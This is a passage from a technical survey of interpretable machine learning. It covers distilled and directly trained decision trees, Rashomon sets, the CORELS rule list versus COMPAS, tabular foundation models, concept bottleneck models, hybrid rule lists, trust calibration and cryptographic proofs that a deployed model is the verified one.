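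In several comparisons, trees trained with a black box's labels did better than ordinary trees, which are trained only on the true labels. In *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018), trees trained on a network's outputs were more accurate than ordinary trees at every depth tested, on handwritten digits and on Connect Four positions. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) enlarged a bank's dataset by a quarter with inputs that a network had labelled. The leaves of the resulting trees grouped customers with similar risks more cleanly than those of ordinary trees. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) also generates additional labelled inputs, but uses them to keep the tree's structure stable when the data change slightly.

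The ordinary trees in the digit, Connect Four and banking comparisons were built with greedy algorithms, so part of the benefit of using a teacher may come from compensating for greedy splits. An optimal tree trained on the true labels would be a stronger baseline.

A complex model can also supply candidate rules for an interpretable model that is then fitted to the true data. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, start from an ensemble of 500 trees that amounts to 32,000 rules. Their algorithm selects a few rules, shortens some of them and fits their weights to the true values. In a survey of household incomes, ten selected rules had an R² of 0.50 on new data, compared with 0.28 for a small single tree and 0.55 for the full ensemble. In their experiments, such models also consistently outperformed tree-based models built directly from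 the data. Because the weights are fitted to the true values, the final model need not repeat the ensemble's errors. A ten-rule model is also easy to verify, since its rules can be active in at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

An interpretable model built with the help of a teacher model can inherit the teacher's faults along with its strengths. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a large pretrained model to decide which pairs of features an additive model should combine, and warns that the additive model can inherit the large model's biases, including spurious combinations.

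A developer must also check that the deployed system no longer uses the teacher. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) uses a black-box teacher to fit a new linear model for each input. In predicting the fuel consumption of cars, this method's error was 48 per cent lower than that of a single linear model, and its accuracy was close to the teacher's. Each prediction has a readable formula, but there is no single formula to verify, and a proof about the system would have to cover the teacher too, because it helps to produce each new formula.

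### Copied and directly trained policies

In control tasks, learning directly means adjusting a tree to earn more reward, without imitating a network. Early attempts did poorly. In the VIPER paper, a directly trained tree reached a reward of only 104 out of 200 on cart-pole after 200,000 practice runs.

Later methods are much better. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) train trees with the gradient method used for networks. A gradient shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the reward, but a tree's choices change in jumps. Their method, SYMPOL, uses the real tree to choose actions and ignores the jumps only when it computes the gradient. The policy is an ordinary tree throughout training, so it needs no conversion at the end. They compared SYMPOL with trees copied from networks by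 a simplified version of VIPER. The table gives average rewards over 25 test runs for six tasks with a finite list of actions, where higher is better.

| Task | Directly trained tree | Copied tree, depth 5 | Copied tree, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Swinging up a jointed arm | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
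| Unlocking a door | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.963 |
| Crossing a room with lava | 0.953 | 0.458 | 0.799 | 0.760 |
| Walking around lava to a goal | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.951 |

Direct training was clearly better for landing the spacecraft and crossing the lava room, but made little difference for unlocking the door. Copying was slightly better in the last task. Every tree was far worse than the network at landing the spacecraft. Across all the tasks in the study, the directly trained trees had about 50 nodes on average, compared with 60 and 292 for the copied trees of depth 5 and 8.

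Tree size probably explains much of the difference. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) reviews earlier evidence that a small tree performs poorly when it imitates a complex policy, because it uses its few leaves ineffectively. Direct training can use them for whatever earns the most reward. Larger copies do better. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), copied trees with up to 1,024 leaves matched their teachers on most tasks. They fell well short on two complex simulated walking and running tasks, but on the spacecraft task the copy beat its teacher, possibly because the teacher network had overfitted. Copying therefore seems best suited to large trees that only a solver will check, and direct training to trees that people are meant to read.

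Direct methods can still lose performance if they train something other than the final model. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, study methods that train a weighted mixture of short programs and pick one program at the end. In one task, performance collapsed when the program was picked, and further training never restored it. To prevent this, they push the mixture towards a single program during training. For balancing a pole on a cart, this produces a one-line program that earns the maximum reward. It checks the sign of a weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed.

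Marton and colleagues also show that reading a deployed policy can reveal what it has not learned. In the last task in the table, the goal and the lava were always in the same places during training, and the directly trained tree solved the task reliably. Its questions showed that it had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, but not to look for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, both this agent and agents controlled by networks got stuck. They then trained a new tree with the goal and lava in random places, which learned to recognise the goal and walk to it.

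## What accuracy an interpretable model gives up

The main objection to learning an interpretable model directly is that it may be less accurate. A hospital that deploys a small decision tree can prove properties of its alarm, but the tree may miss more sick patients than a neural network would. The best model of any kind is necessarily at least as accurate as the best small tree, because small trees are among the options. The size of the difference, and whether an algorithm with limited data finds the better model, depend on the task.

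### Rudin's reply

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When the data form a table of meaningful features, such as age and number of earlier arrests, she finds that neural networks, random forests and boosted trees often predict no better than logistic regression or a short rule list. In 2018, for example, the credit-scoring company FICO asked competition entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on this data, and an additive model won a prize.

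She also objects to comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset, because analysts normally improve their data as they go. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on any fixed version of the data. Her team gained much more by reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting them. The most accurate models they found were sparse.

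Rudin reports that she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Her examples come mostly from health care, criminal justice, energy and credit, where data is usually tabular, and she accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin's explanation for these results is that many different models fit the same data almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) develop the argument formally in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. Let F be a class of models, L̂(f) the average loss of model f on the training data, and f̂ the model in F with the lowest loss. For a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

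R(F, θ) = {f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ}.

If the best model misclassifies 20 per cent of the training examples and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 21 per cent. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the set.

The larger the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Suppose that F has 100,000 models, of which 1 per cent are in the Rashomon set and 526 are simple. If the simple models were a random sample, the chance that none of them was in the set would be about 0.5 per cent. With a Rashomon ratio of 0.1 per cent, F would need 5,156 simple models for the chance to be that low. Semenova and her co-authors call this example artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random.

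Their more realistic theorem replaces random sampling with two assumptions. The loss must change gradually, by at most K times the distance between two models, and every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model within distance δ. Take a complex model f₂ whose loss is within θ − Kδ of the best, and let f₁ be the simple model near it. Then

L̂(f₁) ≤ L̂(f₂) + Kδ ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ,

so f₁ is in the set too.

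The second assumption is hard to meet if "simple" means readable. One result that Semenova and colleagues cite covers functions that are constant on each of N pieces, such as trees with N leaves. With d features, the guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many pieces. With ten features, a tree with 50 leaves would need 51,200 to halve the guaranteed error. The first assumption also excludes a plain count of mistakes, because the count jumps when a label changes. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice.

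They also found indirect evidence on all 52 datasets they examined. As they moved to larger classes of models, such as deeper trees, the lowest training error fell at first and then levelled off, while the Rashomon ratio shrank. They suggest an easy test, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends as a rule of thumb. An analyst runs several different algorithms, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If these perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worth the effort, though it may still fail.

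### Why noisy labels favour simple models

Many outcomes depend partly on chance, so two patients with identical records may fare differently. A short calculation shows how this narrows the gap between models. Suppose that chance flips each label with probability ρ. A model with error rate e then has the error rate

e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = e + ρ(1 − 2e).

Randomly flipping a fraction ρ of binary labels multiplies the difference between any two models' error rates by 1 − 2ρ. If a black box has an error rate of 10 per cent and a small tree 15 per cent, flipping a fifth of the labels raises these rates to 26 and 29 per cent. The gap falls from 5 points to 3, so the tree is now within a tolerance of 3 points.

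*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a second effect, which depends on what analysts do. Noise makes the loss vary more from one example to the next, so training performance becomes a worse guide to performance on new data. Analysts notice this when they test a complex model on held-out examples, and they switch to a simpler class. In experiments with CART, the tree depth that did best on held-out data fell as the researchers added noise. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best one in that class, which makes a good simple model easier to find. The researchers confirmed this for trees of different depths and for linear models, using 19 datasets in all.

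They also flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets and found that the number of near-optimal trees of depth four rose, on average, with the noise. They concede that experiments support the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets better than theory does.

The argument applies to labels that record real events, not to a black box's outputs. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that a complicated model generates its labels without noise, so a simple model that imitates it will generally lose accuracy. A hospital may find that no small tree closely matches its neural network, even though some small tree predicts patients' outcomes as well as the network does. The argument also gives little reason to expect an accurate simple model where the true labels are nearly free of noise, as when people label photographs of cats and dogs.

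### Searching the set

For some model classes, a computer can list the whole Rashomon set. TreeFARMS (2022) does this for sparse decision trees, but it can take enormous amounts of time and memory. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an approximate method that is orders of magnitude faster and usually recovers almost all of the set. Earlier methods required analysts to turn a continuous feature such as age into yes/no questions in advance, which limits the thresholds a tree can use. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes the first algorithm to list the set exactly for continuous features. Methods for rule-based models still scale poorly as the tolerance or the number of candidate rules grows, according to *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026).

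A hospital can use such a list for verification by checking each tree against its safety rules and keeping those that pass. If the list is complete and no tree passes, then every tree in the class that obeys the rules exceeds the tolerance. An approximate list can also supply a tree that passes, but if none does, a tree missing from the list might still obey the rules and be within the tolerance.

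Vidal and Ferry say the question then shifts from which model is most accurate to "which accurate model should we choose?" Two trees in the set can give the same patient different labels, so the choice matters to individuals even when it barely affects average accuracy.

### COMPAS and a list of three rules

The best-known test of the argument concerns COMPAS, the proprietary risk tool used in American courts. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wanted to know whether a transparent model could predict rearrest equally well. Their algorithm, CORELS, uses branch and bound, like the search for optimal sparse decision trees, to find the rule list with the lowest training error plus a penalty for each rule. On data from Broward County in Florida, it produced this list for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested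 again within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Angelino and colleagues divided the data into ten parts and tested the rule lists on each part after training them on the other nine. The rule lists had an average accuracy of 66.5 per cent, compared with 66.0 per cent for COMPAS. This difference is much smaller than the standard deviation across the ten tests, which was almost 2 points, so the two were about equally accurate. None of eight other algorithms, including random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines, did better by a statistically significant margin.

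A reader can verify individual fairness with respect to race from the list alone, because the list never mentions race. It does treat the sexes differently, since it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offences, the best list was again about as accurate as COMPAS, so removing sex did not measurably reduce accuracy. That list predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three.

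### What the comparison establishes

COMPAS is an unusual black box. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that, according to its documentation, it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The tie between CORELS and COMPAS therefore shows that a secret model is not necessarily more accurate than a public one. The evidence that a simple model can match a complex one comes from comparing CORELS with the random forests and boosted trees in the same experiment.

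The comparison also favours CORELS because it was trained on Broward County's own records to predict the same outcome it was tested on. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and Angelino and colleagues counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of arrest, as the news organisation ProPublica had done. Accuracy at one threshold does not show how well a score ranks people by risk, so a court that wants to distinguish high from medium risk would need a further comparison.

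The COMPAS general risk score uses 26 questionnaire items and two ages, according to Rudin, Wang and Coker's *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018). Critics therefore exaggerate somewhat when they contrast the three rules with the 137 answers that COMPAS collects. The number of entries matters because clerks make mistakes. If each entry has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a form with 28 entries contains at least one error about 25 per cent of the time, and a form with three entries about 3 per cent.

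ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants, and made the opposite error more often for white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, denied that the tool was biased, using a different definition of fairness. The CORELS lists show the same pattern of errors, although they do not use race. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because black defendants in the data were younger and had more recorded crimes than white defendants (4.4 on average, compared with 2.6). Even if this explanation is right, it does not settle whether a court should use such predictions.

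ProPublica also fitted a regression to the COMPAS scores and concluded that race raises them even after adjusting for age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues reply that the regression wrongly assumed a straight-line relation with age. They looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors. If the documentation were right, these lowest scores would fall along a straight line as age rises. Instead they fall by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50 and by 0.021 after that. After subtracting this curve from the scores, the researchers found no clear sign that COMPAS depends on race.

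Their reconstruction rests on assumptions too. They had no data on two parts of the score, one covering education and work and the other substance abuse, and they call their formula a conjecture. Anyone can see how the rule list uses age, but people have argued for years about how COMPAS uses it without settling the question.

### Recent benchmarks on tabular data

Rudin made this claim in 2018, when boosted trees were the usual standard for tabular data. Tabular foundation models have since overtaken them on small and medium-sized datasets. Such a model is a large neural network trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table of labeled examples, it predicts labels for new rows without further training.

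*TabTune* (2025) reports that tabular foundation models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, averaging about 85 to 88 per cent against 83 to 86. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the average score on 49 classification tasks was 0.854 for the foundation model TabPFN and 0.828 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 0.010 to 0.047.

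Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) extends the approach to tables with a million rows. On the TabArena benchmark, its strongest version leads all models outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. A 200-point lead means the model wins about 76 per cent of comparisons with its rival. Elo ratings do not measure the size of the wins, and the accuracy figures suggest that many are small.

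*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a number, the methods that usually did best were explainable boosting machines, which are additive models built from many small trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. For classification there was no stable ranking, and a dataset's properties did not predict which method would do best, so a developer who wants an interpretable classifier has to try several. Methods that search for the sparsest model also took much longer to train.

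Billa and colleagues compare interpretable methods with one another, so their results do not measure the difference in accuracy between these methods and a black box. They cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues, centred on additive models, as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But even an interpretable model that matches boosted trees would now be 2 to 4 percentage points less accurate, on average, than the best foundation models, or 200 to 400 more mistakes per 10,000 patients. The gap should be smaller where chance plays a large part, as in predicting rearrest, and may be larger on clean data with complicated patterns.

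The most accurate models are also among the hardest to verify. TabPFN-3's classification model has 53 million parameters, about 700 times as many as the largest image-recognition transformers in the 2026 verification competition. Its predictions also depend on the entire training table, which it processes again each time it makes predictions.

In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replace the last layer of a tabular foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the training labels. A user can then see which training cases counted most. The modified models did as well as existing ones on 55 datasets, but an opaque network still computes the weights, so there is no readable rule from which to prove a property.

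Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers would then know the accuracy gap for their own problem instead of guessing it from averages.

### Images and concepts

A person can't make a useful rule from the individual pixels of a photograph. A decision tree that tests whether pixel 40,112 is brighter than 0.3 is easy to verify, but it means nothing to a doctor and is unlikely to be accurate. Interpretable models for images therefore use a neural network to compute meaningful features first.

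Rudin describes prototype networks, which compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, the network may measure how closely its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows, then take a weighted sum of these similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes from which researchers derived them.

Concept bottleneck models use features that people have named. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced them under that name in 2020. One network, h, predicts a list of concepts from the image, such as wing colour and beak shape. A second model, g, sees only those concepts and predicts the species. Training requires images that people have labelled with both the concepts and the species. Developers can train the two parts separately, or together by minimising

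(error in the label) + λ × (error in the concepts),

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. On a task with 200 bird species and 112 concepts, joint training gave an accuracy of about 80 per cent and separate training about 76 per cent, compared with 82 to 83 per cent for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as the ordinary network.

A user can read the predicted concepts, correct a wrong one and see how the label changes. If g is a small tree or a weighted sum, a solver can also verify it easily, but the proof covers lists of concepts, not images. For example, a proof may show that g always reports severe arthritis when the concept "large bone spur" is present. The system can still miss a patient with a large spur if h fails to detect it, and proving that h detects every large spur would be as hard as verifying any other image network.

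Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in 2021 that the concept predictions can leak information. Because h outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, training can encode other facts about the image in the exact values, and g can use them. A label that seems to follow from a red-wing score of 0.83 may then depend on something unrelated to wings. Forcing each concept to be 0 or 1 prevents this but can reduce accuracy. Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead represent each concept by a list of numbers. This improves accuracy but makes the step from concepts to labels harder to read.

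Labelling concepts by hand is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues avoided it in 2023 by using a language model to list relevant concepts and a network trained on images and captions to score them. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, their model reached about 72 per cent accuracy, about 4 points below the ordinary network they built it on.

### Transformers with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, almost every unit is connected to many others, and each may take part in many unrelated tasks. To make a text model itself easier to read, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero (*Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

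The researchers then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks. They removed as many units as they could while keeping performance on the task above a set level, and fixed each removed unit at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

A person can follow every step of one circuit that determines whether a model closes a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. In an early layer, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes the two types. A later layer uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark.

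Interpretable transformers give up far more than interpretable models for tabular data. The researchers estimate that sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of equal ability, and they had not managed to scale the approach beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They also began to link sparse models to existing ordinary ones, so that people might study the ordinary models through the sparse ones. A sparse model used this way is a kind of surrogate and, like other surrogates, does not exactly match the model it stands in for.

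These models are also not interpretable as a whole. People can read a circuit for one narrow task, but not the complete rule by which the model predicts text. A solver may be able to certify such a circuit, but the certificate would not by itself cover the full model. The same is true of the circuits in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*.

### Letting a black box handle the rest

A developer who cannot accept the loss of accuracy can use an interpretable model for some inputs and a black box for others. *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy* (Frost, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) studies rule lists that pass an input to a black box when no rule applies. Coverage is the share of training examples that the rules decide.

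The algorithm builds the list one rule at a time. It considers only rules that apply to a large enough share of the data, and picks the one with the lowest mistake rate on examples that no earlier rule has decided. It stops when coverage reaches a target. If some list of k rules has coverage c and a mistake rate of b on the examples it decides, then with suitable settings the algorithm finds a list with at most 4k rules, coverage of at least c/2 and a mistake rate of at most 4b. For example, if the best list has 5 rules, covers 80 per cent of patients and is wrong about 3 per cent of those, the guarantee is at most 20 rules, at least 40 per cent coverage and a mistake rate of at most 12 per cent. Each new rule may also combine up to k of the original conditions, so it can take longer to read.

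The results in practice were much better than the guarantee. Frost and colleagues ran tests on 13 datasets and chose the longest list that kept the hybrid's error on validation data within half a percentage point of the black box's. The table shows six of the datasets.

| Task | Accuracy of the black box | Accuracy of the hybrid | Share decided by rules | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 82.1% | 81.9% | 12.4% | 1 |
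| Diabetes | 75.9% | 75.6% | 62.6% | 4 |
| Spam | 95.6% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 20 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 72.3% | 72.1% | 98.4% | 28 |
| Bank marketing | 89.9% | 89.8% | 99.1% | 9 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 66.8% | 66.6% | 99.9% | 15 |

The losses in accuracy are small partly because of how the researchers chose the lists, so coverage, the share of cases the rules decide, is more informative. For reoffending, bank marketing and credit risk, the rules cover almost every case and could replace the black box with little loss of accuracy. For heart disease, they could replace it for only one patient in eight. Average coverage across all 13 datasets was 68.6 per cent.

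### Which inputs a proof about the rules covers

When a rule in such a list decides an input, it fixes the output regardless of what the black box would have predicted. Frost and colleagues call this sufficiency. A proof about the rules therefore covers the deployed system's behavior on every input the rules decide, but not on other inputs.

Suppose a hospital puts two rules in front of its black box. The first sounds the alarm if oxygen is low and the pulse is fast, and the second keeps it silent if both are normal. These rules decide four of the eight combinations of oxygen, pulse and fever. They guarantee an alarm for low oxygen with a fast pulse, but the black box still decides for patients with low oxygen and a normal pulse. To ensure that low oxygen always triggers the alarm, the hospital can verify the black box on those remaining inputs alone, which may be easier than verifying it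 everywhere. Alternatively, it can add the rule "if oxygen is low, sound the alarm" at the top of the list, which requires no proof about the black box.

Proving a property that involves several inputs requires more of the rules. A fairness proof for two people who differ only in sex needs rules that classify both of them, and a robustness proof needs rules that give the same label to every point in an input's neighbourhood.

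High coverage may also be misleading, because it measures the share of people the rules classify, not the share of possible inputs. In the experiments, each new rule had to classify at least 1 to 20 per cent of the training data, depending on the settings. A rare but dangerous combination of signs therefore cannot have its own rule, just as it cannot have its own leaf in an optimal sparse tree. Unless a broader rule includes it, the black box classifies those patients, so a hospital has to write the rules for them itself.

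Some hybrid models use a separate learned gate to route each input to either the interpretable model or the black box. Two patients may then satisfy the same rule, but the gate may send only one of them to the interpretable model. Verifying such a system requires proofs about both the rules and which inputs the gate sends to each model. If the gate is a neural network, it is also a black box that has to be verified.

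## Whether directly learned models earn more trust

Proofs about a model can help establish whether people should rely on it, but people's actual reliance may differ. Nurses may ignore an alarm even after their hospital proves that it follows a safety rule, and they may rely on an alarm that nobody has checked.

### Trust and trustworthiness

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) describes trust as the user's willingness to let a system's results influence decisions. Trustworthiness is a characteristic of the system and depends on how well it serves a particular task. A bank's classifier may be trustworthy for sorting routine loan applications but not for detecting fraud.

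Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) takes the term from the researchers Lee and See, for whom a user's confidence should track what the system can and cannot do. *CRiDiT* (2026), which presents a testbed for measuring trust while people use a system, puts the idea in symbols. Let H be an estimate of the user's trust and M an estimate of the system's trustworthiness. Trust is calibrated if

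|H − M| ≤ τ,

where designers choose a smaller tolerance τ when the stakes are higher. With H = 0.9, M = 0.6 and τ = 0.1, the user trusts the system too much.

Trusting an automated system too much or too little can be fatal. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, cites the pilots of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, who kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter failed, and the captain of the cruise ship Costa Concordia, who left the computer's route and struck a reef.

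Trust can match a system's trustworthiness by luck. A nurse who obeys every alarm because the manufacturer is famous has the right level of trust if the alarm is good, but she would obey a bad one too. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust therefore counts as calibrated or warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers typically test this by varying how good a system is and measuring whether people's reliance changes with it.

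Gisolfi claims that his formal proofs make AI systems more trustworthy, but his thesis does not address how they affect people's sense of trust. He adds that no evidence can force a person to trust a model, and that most people trust elevators without understanding them. A proof gives people better grounds for relying on a model but does not change the model, which becomes more trustworthy only if developers use the counterexamples to repair or replace it.

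### What a user has to believe

Even someone who has a proof must take several things on trust. The table compares four ways of establishing that a deployed classifier has a property.

| The user must believe that… | Uncertified surrogate | Certified equivalent surrogate | Direct verification of the black box | Directly learned interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the property captures what people need | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
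| the domain includes every input that matters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the check of the property is correct | Yes, for the surrogate | Yes, for the surrogate | Yes, for the black box | Yes, but a person can repeat it if the model is small |
| the surrogate agrees with the original | Yes, without proof | Yes, on the strength of a second proof | Not needed | Not needed |
| the checked model is the one in use | Yes, for the original that the surrogate imitates | Yes, for the original in the equivalence proof | Yes | Yes |

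The uncertified surrogate is the weakest option, because the user has to accept without proof that it agrees with the black box. In the hospital alarm example, the two models disagree, and the conclusion about low oxygen is false.

The advantage over a certified surrogate is smaller. If each belief has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5 per cent with a certified surrogate and at most 4 per cent with a directly learned model. If the equivalence proof is sound, dropping it mostly saves work and adds little to the user's confidence.

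Verifying the black box directly does not require an equivalence proof either, but an interpretable model is easier to check. A nurse can confirm a rule about a four-leaf tree by looking at the leaves, whereas confirming a rule about a neural network means trusting a verifier's result or relying on a long proof that only another program can check. For a tree with thousands of leaves, the nurse also needs a program, though a much simpler one.

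Learning an interpretable model directly gives no more reason to hold the first two beliefs. A developer can write the wrong safety rule for a tree as easily as for a network, or prove the right rule on a domain that leaves out some patients.

### Proving which model is running

A company may update a model after verifying it, or use one model for auditors and another for customers. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documentation and standard access were generally not enough to verify that the evaluated model was the one being served.

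If an interpretable model is public, people can partly check whether it was used in their own cases. A defendant who knows the three-rule list for predicting rearrest can apply it to his own record and compare the result with the court's. A mismatch would show that the court's software uses another rule or another record. A match does not verify other people's cases, but each of them can make the same comparison.

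Owners of secret models need cryptography to prove claims about them. The basic tool is a commitment, a short piece of data that the owner computes from the model's weights and publishes. It reveals nothing about the weights, and the owner cannot later find different weights that fit it. The owner can then give a zero-knowledge proof that a statement about the committed weights is true, which reveals nothing else about them.

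Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, use these tools to prove local robustness, meaning that a network keeps its label for every input within a small distance of a given one. Their system, PANDA, works as follows:

1. The owner and the person checking the claim agree on the input, the distance and the layout of the network.
2. The owner privately runs CROWN, the method behind several leading network verifiers, to compute linear bounds on the values in each layer.
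3. The owner commits to the weights and to all of these bounds.
4. The owner proves in zero knowledge that every bound follows from the weights and the earlier bounds, and that the final bounds rule out a change of label.

The last step includes showing that a straight line stays above or below a unit's curved activation function throughout an interval, which contains too many points to check one by one because there are infinitely many. For the S-shaped functions common in neural networks, Zhong and colleagues prove that it is enough to check four points: the two ends of the interval and the two places where the curve is as steep as the line. The line can only come closest to the curve, or cross it by the most, at one of these points. Finding good lines takes a long search, but the owner can do that outside the cryptographic proof and prove only that the chosen lines are valid.

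For networks with 2.9 million parameters that recognise handwritten digits, a proof took four to six minutes to produce and 10 to 14 seconds to check. An earlier system could handle only about 100 parameters. Secrecy still slows verification, since producing a proof took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as running CROWN alone on the larger networks. The timed software used simpler versions of the protocols that do not fully hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues estimate that fully hiding them would slow the software only by a small constant factor.

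Each proof covers the neighbourhood of one input and applies to a version of the network with rounded numbers. Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of rounding but did not prove a limit on it, so the proofs do not strictly cover the same network run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

A certificate of this kind is about the committed network, and the company could still run a different one. To close the gap, it has to prove for each answer that the committed network produced it. Two statements then refer to the same commitment:

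- The network behind this commitment has the property.
- The network behind this commitment gave this output for this input.

Because the owner cannot fit two networks to one commitment, the property must hold for the network that gave the answer.

Full proofs of the second statement are slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes per answer for a language model with 13 billion parameters, and proposes a spot check that takes milliseconds. The server commits to the value of every unit in the calculation. The client picks a random output unit and checks that its value follows from the committed weights and the values in the layer before. It then repeats the check on a random unit in that earlier layer, and continues back to the input.

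The test needs to follow a whole path because two models often differ visibly only in their late layers, so checking one random unit would usually miss the difference. In experiments with an image classifier and a language model, the path test caught every substituted model that behaved very differently from the original. A test that caught only 30 per cent of false answers would still have a 99.9 per cent chance of exposing a company that cheated on 20 queries.

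The spot check detects a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the committed one, so it is useful against a company that swaps in a fairer model for auditors, a use that Anchuri and colleagues mention. But a proved safety rule covers every input, and a model altered to break the rule for one patient in a million may differ too little from the original for the spot check to detect. Linking a certificate for all inputs to the running model therefore requires the slower, exact kind of proof.

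These methods weaken one argument for interpretable models, because a company can now certify some properties of a model without publishing it. They do not help outsiders find a fault that nobody thought to specify.

### Looking for unspecified faults

Shen, who is sceptical about the importance of interpretability, grants that someone who reads a model can notice a fault before working out which rule it breaks. For example, a reader may conclude that a model is unfair and only later identify the definition of fairness it violates. A reader can also think of troublesome inputs without having any data on them.

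Shen finds reading a model's reasoning most useful for negative evidence. His example is an image classifier that relied on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Knowing this is enough to predict that the classifier will do badly on pictures of sauce without a spoon. But dozens of reassuring observations would not show that a model performs well.

This benefit comes from the model being short and clear, regardless of how developers obtained it. A readable surrogate proved equivalent to the black box offers the same benefit, while a directly learned tree with thousands of leaves offers little. The benefit also depends on people noticing what the model shows.

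### Experiments with house prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people do notice. In their first experiment, 1,250 Americans recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. For the apartments in the main comparisons, all the models made the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented them.

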